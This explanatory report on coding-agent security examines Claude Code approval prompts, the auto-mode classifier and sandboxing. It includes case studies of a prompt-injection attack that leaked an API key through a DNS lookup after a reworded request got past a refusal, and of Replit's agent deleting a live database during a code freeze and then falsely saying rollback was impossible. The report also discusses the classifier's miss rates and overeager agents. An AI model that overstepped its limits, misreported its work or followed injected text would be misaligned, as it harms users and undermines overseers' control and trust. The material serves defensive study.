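It is harder to limit an agent to the privileges of whoever wrote its input when the agent runs on a developer's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the developer's files, the project's libraries and often web pages, and strangers wrote much of this material. If reading one paragraph by a stranger reduced the agent to a stranger's rights, it could no longer edit the project.

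Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* shows what can happen when the rights stay as they are. In 2025 Claude Code could read any file in the project without asking, but it needed the developer's approval for shell commands, except those on a list that Anthropic considered harmless. The researcher hid instructions in a source file and had Claude Code look at it. The agent followed them, took an API key from the project's settings and passed it to a network diagnostic command on the list. Such commands look up internet names, and a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server that answers it. The key reached the researcher's server without any approval prompt appearing.

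This was a demonstration, and there is no sign that anyone used the flaw for a real theft. The researcher reported it on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic had fixed it by June 6. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attributes it to an overly broad list of safe commands. The researcher had proposed removing the network commands from that list so that the agent would have to ask before using them.

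That repair blocks one way for data to leave but doesn't stop a file from redirecting the session. The model refused the researcher's first, more direct attempts, so its training provided some protection, but a reworded request succeeded.

When Claude Code read the hostile file, the author of the hidden text began directing the work as well as the developer. This matters for assumption 3 because little else changed. The same process kept running under the developer's account, with the same approval list and access to the same keys, so an operating system that had assessed the session at launch would have found nothing new to assess.

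GitHub's pull_request_target jobs also become less trustworthy partway through, when they fetch a stranger's code. Software can recognise that step, so GitHub could add a check to its checkout tool. An agent has no such step, because it reads files routinely and nothing reliably distinguishes a hostile file from the rest.

Even text that the user submits may have come from someone else. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran an internal exercise and persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done so too. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's request could not have helped, because the user had submitted the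 malicious instructions. Anthropic concludes that only controls in the environment could have prevented the leak, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

A sandbox chosen at launch can still be adequate if the person choosing it plans for the least trustworthy state the session may reach. A developer who opens Claude Code to fix a typo would then have to pick restrictions suited to an agent following an attacker's instructions. Even those restrictions must allow the connections the agent needs, which can be misused. Anthropic's Cowork product later leaked files through an address that its sandbox correctly allowed.

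### How often injections succeed

These precautions matter because injections still sometimes work. Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers who could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives much higher figures for the model that Cline's agent used, also from a Gray Swan test.

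The table compares the measured rates with what the earlier calculation for independent attempts would predict from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts: independent / measured | 100 attempts: independent / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 38% / 33.6% | 99% / 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 1% / not reported | 9.5% / 5–6% |

Attackers with many attempts succeeded less often than they would have if the attempts were independent, even though they could learn from their failures. This is probably because some combinations of task and attack almost never work, while others work repeatedly. If so, an average of 4.7% is a poor guide to how vulnerable any particular agent is, and it is compatible with Khan's success in every test. Cline's agent may have been an especially easy target because the title sat inside the developers' own prompt, where a model trained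 to distrust web pages and tool results has less reason to distrust text.

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 documents a month, and each hostile document has a 0.1% chance of hijacking it. Nearly all the documents are harmless, and only the hostile ones add to the risk. If ten are hostile, the chance of at least one success that month is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. If all 5,000 were hostile, it would be about 99%. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, ten hostile documents would give a 38% chance. A company that runs 1,000 of these agents, each reading ten hostile documents a month, should expect about ten hijacked agents a month at the 0.1% rate.

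The calculation again assumes that each agent's risk is independent. But agents that share a model and similar software also share weaknesses, so an attack text that works on one may work on hundreds. This clustering makes both quiet months and very bad months more likely for a company than the calculation implies.

Khan worked on a copy of Cline's repository. An attacker could also practise on a copy until some wording worked, then open a single issue on the real project, so Cline would have seen only one attempt. For an agent whose setup is public, an attack's success rate after 100 attempts is therefore a better guide to the risk than its success rate after one.

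Later models have done better in some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the documentation for two newer Anthropic models, finds that resistance to injected text has improved again. It also finds a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tends to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. An agent that handles public issues will meet such claims, since anyone can write that a maintainer has approved a step.

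The browser result is the best evidence that training and safeguards might make injection rare enough to ignore, but it covers only 129 scenarios, and attackers look for scenarios that a test left out. Even if the 129 were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Rates also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards. The rate was far higher in a browser without safeguards. The 7.03% rate is about seventy times the 0.1% that Anthropic gave for the older Opus 4.7, but the tests differ, and it seems unlikely that the model got seventy times worse. An operator who wants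 a figure for a particular agent would have to test attacks on that agent.

### Why escaping characters does not help

Almost everything in the Cline incident has a precedent that involved no agent. According to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, the Ultralytics attacker got in through a script injection that someone had already reported. The attacker then reached the release job through the cache, and a leftover token allowed a second round. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* describes how, in August 2025, a pull request's title ran as code in the repository of nx, a widely used build tool. Ordinary human-written code can therefore give a stranger's text the rights of a project. Khan also considers the individual parts of the Cline attack old, and sees the danger in how easily an agent connects them.

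The first link in the chain is different and needs a different fix. GitHub Security Lab described script injection as early as January 2021. The author of a CI job writes a short shell script with a placeholder for, say, an issue's title, and GitHub inserts the real title before the shell reads the script. The shell uses punctuation to tell where text ends and the next command begins. As GitHub's *Script injections* explains, a title with the right punctuation can end the text early, and the shell then treats the rest of the title as a command.

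Developers can escape the special characters, marking them so that the shell reads them as plain text. More reliably, they can put the title in an environment variable, a named value that the script refers to. The shell works out the script's structure before it looks up the title, so the title can no longer add a command. GitHub warns that this does not make the text trustworthy, and a later step could still misuse it. But the fix works at that point in the script for every possible title.

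Neither method would have protected Cline's agent. The titles that worked on it contained instructions in ordinary English, and the agent had to read the title to do its job. Removing every quotation mark and semicolon would not have changed the meaning of those instructions.

David C makes the same argument about SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. A website that pastes a visitor's input into the text of a query may let the visitor rewrite the query. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the query and the input separately, so the database never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and input as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

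Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data and train models to give those parts less weight. David C thinks these measures are useful because they make attacks harder. Lists of forbidden phrases are less promising, because an attacker can always reword them. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concentrate on limiting what it can do. Hardy's capabilities wouldn't make the model any less confused, but they still have some value on this view because a confused agent can't use a token it doesn't have.

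A partial defence that ships with every model may well prevent more harm than a perfect one that developers forget to use. By David C's own account, SQL injection had been known since the 1990s and still peaked around 2010, because few websites had dealt with it. The case for a partial defence seems right for agents with modest access, but it is less convincing for a job from which an attacker can reach a publishing token. Nobody can inspect an agent's prompt and conclude that prompt injection will fail, the way a reviewer can rule out SQL injection by checking that a website sends all of its queries with parameters.

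*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data could still mislead a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. A triage agent might ignore every command in a bug report and still copy the name of a malicious package from it into its own install command. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they prevent a false address from altering the query but the database still stores it.

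A project can usually fix a script injection by moving the issue title into a variable, and the job can keep running. Cline removed its triage job and stopped using the cache in jobs that held publishing credentials. It told Khan that any replacement would limit the agent's access more strictly.

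## Claude Code's approval prompts: can people review what agents run?

Nobody watched Cline's triage agent while it worked. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, the developer is usually present, so the obvious safeguard is to have them approve each command before it runs. That safeguard depends on assumption 4, that there is little enough code for people to review. Claude Code is a good test case because Anthropic started with this safeguard, collected data on how people used it, and has since replaced it as the default.

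### From a prompt for every command to a classifier

At launch, Claude Code needed the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and know what a recursive delete does. Within weeks, users showed approval fatigue, giving each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

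Anthropic first responded by having Claude Code ask for approval less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox in which the operating system confines the agent's writes to the project folder and denies network access by default. Most commands inside those limits run without a prompt, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break its isolation. Some users preferred a flag that switches off every permission prompt.

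Anthropic then had a model answer the prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a research preview in March 2026. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval, which the documentation recommends for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

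According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, since version control lets the user inspect and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that judges each one as it comes up.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. It also withholds tool outputs, because injected text usually arrives there. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back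 to asking the person for approval.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's earlier telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% and interprets this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review commands carefully. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that people grew more careless either, since the users and the commands may have changed.

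Anthropic's data on how Claude Code users respond to plans is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people will object when they understand what they are being asked to approve.

Many users have also chosen to stop reviewing. By Anthropic's count, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. These rules often approve anything passed to the Python or Node interpreter, which in practice lets the agent run any program.

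*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects these habits with actual damage. It examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

### The test with 1,053 testers

To compare people with the classifier directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

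The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

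Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Part of the drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The early figure seems more important than the decline, because it means testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even when their attention was fresh. Fatigue therefore can't be the whole explanation, and shorter sessions would not have made manual review reliable.

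Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has an interest in the result because auto mode lets Claude work longer without interruption. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the categories in the classifier's block rules, the test was easier than real use. Swapping in a command unrelated to the agent's work may also have made the test easier. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the study does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands.

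The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Developers guarding their own machines would probably do better, but they would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier. Stronger motivation seems unlikely to close a gap that large for obviously dangerous commands.

A second comparison, from real use, is weaker because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at about the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. If users kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as the documentation now recommends, more harm would appear in the manual sessions even if both checks were equally good.

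### How long the reading would take

Suppose that a reviewer really did read everything. Wang and Zheng write that a single agent task may run installers, tests, downloads and generated Python snippets "dozens of times per minute". Take 24 commands a minute, and assume that 18 are one-liners that need five seconds each and that six run a short script that needs a minute. The reading time for one minute of the agent's work is then

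18 × 5 s + 6 × 60 s = 450 s, or 7.5 minutes.

A reviewer would need seven and a half hours to read what the agent does in an hour. If the agent had to wait for each answer, it would be working about 12% of the time.

These reading times are guesses, and five seconds is not long for a command with several parts. Agents run 24 commands a minute only in busy stretches, since they also spend time generating text and waiting for tests. But even at two commands a minute, with the same mix of commands, the reviewer would spend 37 seconds on each minute of the agent's work.

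Removing 84% of the prompts evenly would still leave the busy case at 1.2 minutes of reading per minute of work, more than one person can do. Developers also run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open. Even after the reduction, four busy sessions would need nearly five full-time readers.

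People have always run more code than they read. Developers install packages from strangers several times a week without opening the setup scripts. When a team does review a build script, it reads the script once and then runs it thousands of times. An agent's script for finding duplicate order numbers may run only once, so reviewing it means reading the whole script for a single run. Someone approving an agent's command also has to work out what it is for, which a developer typing their own command already knows.

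### Commands that hide the code they run

The estimate also assumes that the prompt contains the code, but often it contains only the name of a program. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that proposes the command `make clean && make` to remove old build files and recompile. What the command does depends on a file in the project called a Makefile. Approving the same prompt could delete a folder of temporary files in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

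Likewise, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. Approved commands may also go beyond the limits people believe they have set. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools access anything outside the project folder, but Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

Malicious Makefiles were a problem before agents, but an agent may have written or edited the Makefile minutes before running it, in a mode where edits need no approval. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the contents when an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it. The classifier can do this because the tool call that writes the file contains the text. It is less able to judge a script that was already in the project, because it doesn't receive the output when the agent reads a file.

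### Reading code before merging it

Reviewing a pull request differs from answering an approval prompt because no agent is waiting for an answer, the reviewer can see the whole change, and the team can still reject it before it reaches users. But the review covers only what ends up in the repository, so it misses a one-off script that totals the March sales or a command that read a password while the agent was working.

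Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample, which came from LinkedIn posts, referrals and a paid survey platform, doesn't represent developers in general.

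The volume of code is also growing. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

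AI may account for only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same month, their preferred estimate of the gain was about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of other changes at the company.

Reviewers did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved twice as many without commenting. The share of pull requests that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

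Other data point the same way, with some qualifications. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers could have reasonably come to trust a tool that kept doing good work, or they could have stopped reading the code.

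*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For developers who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that other AI agents wrote most of the reviews the rest received.

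### Whether reverts measure security

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly at the company that He and colleagues studied, despite the thinner review. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix in the next 7 or 14 days than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that reverts don't capture defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

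Reverts are an even weaker measure of security. Teams revert a change when they notice it has broken something, and a vulnerability usually breaks nothing until an attacker uses it. Cline's triage job did its work for 50 days before Cline removed it. Until then, a count of reverts would have classed the job as a success, and a check for bug fixes within 14 days would also have missed the vulnerability.

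The number of problems can also grow while their share of changes stays stable. Reverts per developer did rise at the company, by a factor of about 1.4, though more slowly than pull requests. If the proportion of changes with a security flaw had stayed constant, twice as many changes would have introduced twice as many flaws. A better measure would count the vulnerabilities eventually found in code from each period, but that takes years and depends on how hard people look.

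### Reviewing plans, or only what cannot be undone

One way to handle the volume is to review plans instead of commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the coding agent Devin as an example. Plans are short and written at a level that people can judge, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do judge them. Reviewing plans should catch many cases where the agent has misunderstood the goal.

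Approving a plan is less useful when the danger lies in the details. In one incident from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete. Most people would approve a plan to delete stale branches. The mistake was in the list, which the agent would have made only after a person approved the plan. The person would also be approving the plan before the agent had read any content that might redirect it.

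Another reply is to interrupt people only for actions they cannot undo. Claude Code still asks about deletions of certain critical folders in nearly every configuration, and engineers at Nuro have forbidden recursive deletes outright. With so few prompts, people would not get into the habit of approving everything. But the Makefile example shows that the text of a command often doesn't indicate whether its effects can be undone.

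Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore propose running the command before judging it. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. Caper keeps the effects if they look acceptable and restores the snapshot if they don't.

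Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper, and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper also blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The researchers built this benchmark around the weakness that Caper addresses, so its advantage probably won't be as large in ordinary work. On 682 tasks from another group's benchmark, the gap was smaller, with harm in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and at least 14.8% with the other systems.

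Caper makes deletions inside the container reversible, so nobody needs to approve them beforehand. It still can't take back an email or an uploaded file once it has been sent, so it has to cut off the network while it decides. People could then focus on the actions that reach outside the container.

### How often the classifier is wrong

The third reply is auto mode itself. Its measured error rates vary widely with the test:

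| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Bad actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4%, on 10,000 ordinary tool calls |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | same |
| 1,053 commands from the testers' study | 11% | not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after repairs | 7% | not reported |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, April 2026 | 70% | 32% |
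| Ambiguous operations tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |

An overeager action is one in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user did not authorise, such as using a password it happened to find. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on about nine misses among only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%.

The last two rows come from outside researchers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose exact targets were not, such as cleaning up old files without specifying whose. The classifier allowed 70% of the out-of-scope actions that reached it. The whole system allowed 81%, because more than a third of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. When the expected command was missing,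 agents often got the same result by editing a file.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* used the same requests with newer models in November. Claude Code's checker allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. The checkers in two rival products did worse. Codex's allowed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's allowed 28 of 35. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

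Both tests are deliberately hard, and Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict the 17%. Still, the tests help explain the misses. Anthropic found that the classifier usually detects the danger but then wrongly infers consent. It may treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. When the researchers in the November study added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

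A developer knows which jobs on the cluster are their own. A classifier that receives only "cancel my job" and an identification number can't tell, because the list showing who owns each job is a tool output, which it doesn't see. This knowledge hardly matters for the clearly dangerous commands used in the study with 1,053 testers. The study shows that the classifier is much better than the testers at noticing an obviously destructive command among routine ones, but not that it would beat an attentive user at telling the right target from a similar one.

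### A second opinion is not a boundary

The software developer Simon Willison objects to auto mode on principle. When it launched, he wrote that AI-based protections against prompt injection are "non-deterministic by nature", and that a coding agent should run in a robust sandbox by default. He also noticed that auto mode allowed an agent to install the packages in a project's requirements file, so it would not stop an attack through a compromised package like the one that had hit the AI library LiteLLM that same day.

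Claude Code's checker is non-deterministic. In the November study, it judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests, and allowed 13, then 10, then 16 of them. An operating system that forbids writing outside a folder blocks every attempt, whatever the reason for it.

Auto mode has a better record against injected instructions. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average when the latest models ran with permission checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

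Willison's objection also applies to people. The testers allowed 86% of the dangerous commands, and their performance depended on how many prompts they had already seen. A permission prompt was never a boundary like a sandbox, even when a developer answered it. The evidence favours the classifier over a tired person for spotting plainly destructive commands.

Anthropic accepts the larger point and describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". But new sessions start in auto mode without the sandbox, and users who want the operating system to restrict shell commands have to turn it on themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions personally for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An engineer doing that would see fewer prompts than the testers did and would know the system at risk, so the 13.6% figure is probably a poor guide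 to how many mistakes they would catch.

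## The Replit database deletion: damage without an attacker

An approval prompt protects a user only if the agent stops to ask. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, although its user had told it to change nothing without permission. No outsider had planted text for the agent to read, and nobody involved wanted the data gone.

Replit's agent builds, tests and publishes applications that people describe in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts.

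### What the agent deleted and what came back

On July 18 Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database during a "code freeze", a period in which he had forbidden all changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one that serves an app's real users, and said this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025).

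When asked for an explanation, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates an explanation after the event as it generates any other text. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by The Register, quotes Lemkin's post of July 19: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

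Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, and its false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

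### Why a sandbox would not have helped

A sandbox only keeps damage from spreading outside it. Lemkin's database was inside, because the agent was working on it, so even a sandbox that worked perfectly would not have prevented the deletion.

Most precedents for isolating code assume that the harm comes from a hostile author who wants something outside the isolated environment. Lampson, Saltzer and Schroeder also considered accidents, but least privilege can limit the damage from an accident only by removing access that the job doesn't need.

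*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage. A wrong action by the model was a cause in 130 of them, and prompt injection was a cause in 21. Public reports probably undercount attacks, because people notice missing files more easily than a stolen password. Even so, a defence aimed only at attackers would miss most of these cases.

The errors often look like diligence. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks for a casual clean-up of a folder containing some rubbish, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything, and an automatic check recorded a success because the rubbish was gone.

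*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 tasks of this kind. In one, the agent must append a second file to a first, using a script that won't add the same text twice if run again. To prevent duplicates, the agent emptied the second file after copying it. Frontier agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm the benchmark tests for. The 37% doesn't show how often agents would avoid harm in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which some weaker model had already done harm. The 95% is more informative, because it means that a check for task completion alone would have passed nearly all of these runs.

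Researchers have paid less attention to such errors than to attacks. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*. One found that agents took harmless-looking actions outside the task's scope at rates of up to 17.1%, but none of the six papers on access control addressed such actions.

### The rights a coding agent needs

Lemkin's agent had broad access because building an app requires it. The table lists the main rights and whether each can destroy data.

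| Stage | Right | Can it destroy data? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Write and delete project files | Yes, if no other copy exists |
| Build | Change the database's structure | Yes, since removing a column removes its contents |
| Build | Install packages | Indirectly, through their setup scripts |
| Test | Run the app and its tests | Yes, if they use the live database |
| Test | Read logs and sample records | No, though it can expose them |
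| Deploy | Publish a new version | Yes, if publishing also alters the live database |
| Deploy | Create and remove servers and storage | Yes |

In most of these rows, the useful action and the destructive one need the same permission. Many tests, for example, begin by emptying the database so that every run starts from the same state. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Narrowing the agent's rights from step to step, as in the GitLab example, would help with servers and publishing, but less with the database, which an agent building this app has to change repeatedly.

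The access was dangerous because Replit used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. When an agent wipes a separate development database, its user loses a few minutes, but here the same command wiped the real records.

### Separate databases and a planning mode

Within days, Masad announced that Replit would separate the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, and for most apps it reads live data through a read-only copy. This restriction would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent had concluded from its empty queries.

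The agent's one remaining route to the live data is through publishing. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the production database. It first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the old column with its contents. The last check is again a prompt to the user, and many of Replit's customers chose the service because they lack the technical knowledge to judge such a change.

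The second fix was a planning mode, in which the user can discuss the work with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a code freeze. A team that declares a freeze usually wants to keep working elsewhere while the live system stays unchanged. Planning mode stops that work too, and its protection ends when the user switches back to building.

Lemkin's freeze existed only as sentences in the conversation. In 56 of the 290 reports, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the software had dropped the instruction from the context while condensing a long session, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a better model alone could not fix that. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke another freeze seconds later. A freeze that removed the agent's write access would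 not have depended on the model keeping the instruction in context.

### Undoing actions instead of forbidding them

Replit also improved its rollback system. Someone has to recognise harmful actions in advance to forbid them, and the harmful actions in the table above look just like useful ones. With reliable rollback, the agent can keep its access and someone can judge the result afterwards instead.

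The simplest form is a snapshot, a copy of the state at one moment. According to Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, Replit starts a rollback by making a branch of the database as it was at the chosen moment. It then builds the old version of the app in a temporary environment and connects it to the branch. The user can try the result, and if they confirm, the branch replaces the current database.

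*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes by recording them separately from the real files. The agent sees its edits as though they were real, but only the user can commit them. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the goal, but they were still waiting for the user's review. Eleven tasks is a small test, but staging protects the files even when the agent misses the damage.

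Delayed deletion is less burdensome. The system hides the data immediately and destroys it only after a waiting period. If a user removes a whole production database, Replit keeps it for seven days.

All of this depends on keeping the copy out of the agent's reach. Git, the usual tool for recovering earlier versions of code, stores its history in a folder that the agent can delete, and it doesn't save files that the project is set to ignore. Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully recovered, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

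Restoring a snapshot also erases any good changes made since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether one could undo a single bad change while keeping a later good one, and restoring the full snapshot failed in all 300 cases for this reason. If a shop takes 50 orders an hour and notices a bad deletion after six hours, restoring the earlier state loses 300 orders. This may be why Replit's rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and why restoring production data is a separate procedure.

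### What rollback cannot undo

*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into three kinds. Reversible actions, such as clearing a draft, leave no trace once undone. Compensatable actions have lasting effects that a second action can offset. For example, a correction can offset a mistaken message. Irreversible actions include completed payments.

Disclosure is the hardest case for a rollback system because restoring a file doesn't erase a copy that someone else has. Some leaked data, such as a customer's medical history, can't be replaced the way a password can. YoloFS therefore requires the user's permission before the agent reads a sensitive file, which is a return to forbidding things in advance. As with Caper, reversibility doesn't replace limits on network access.

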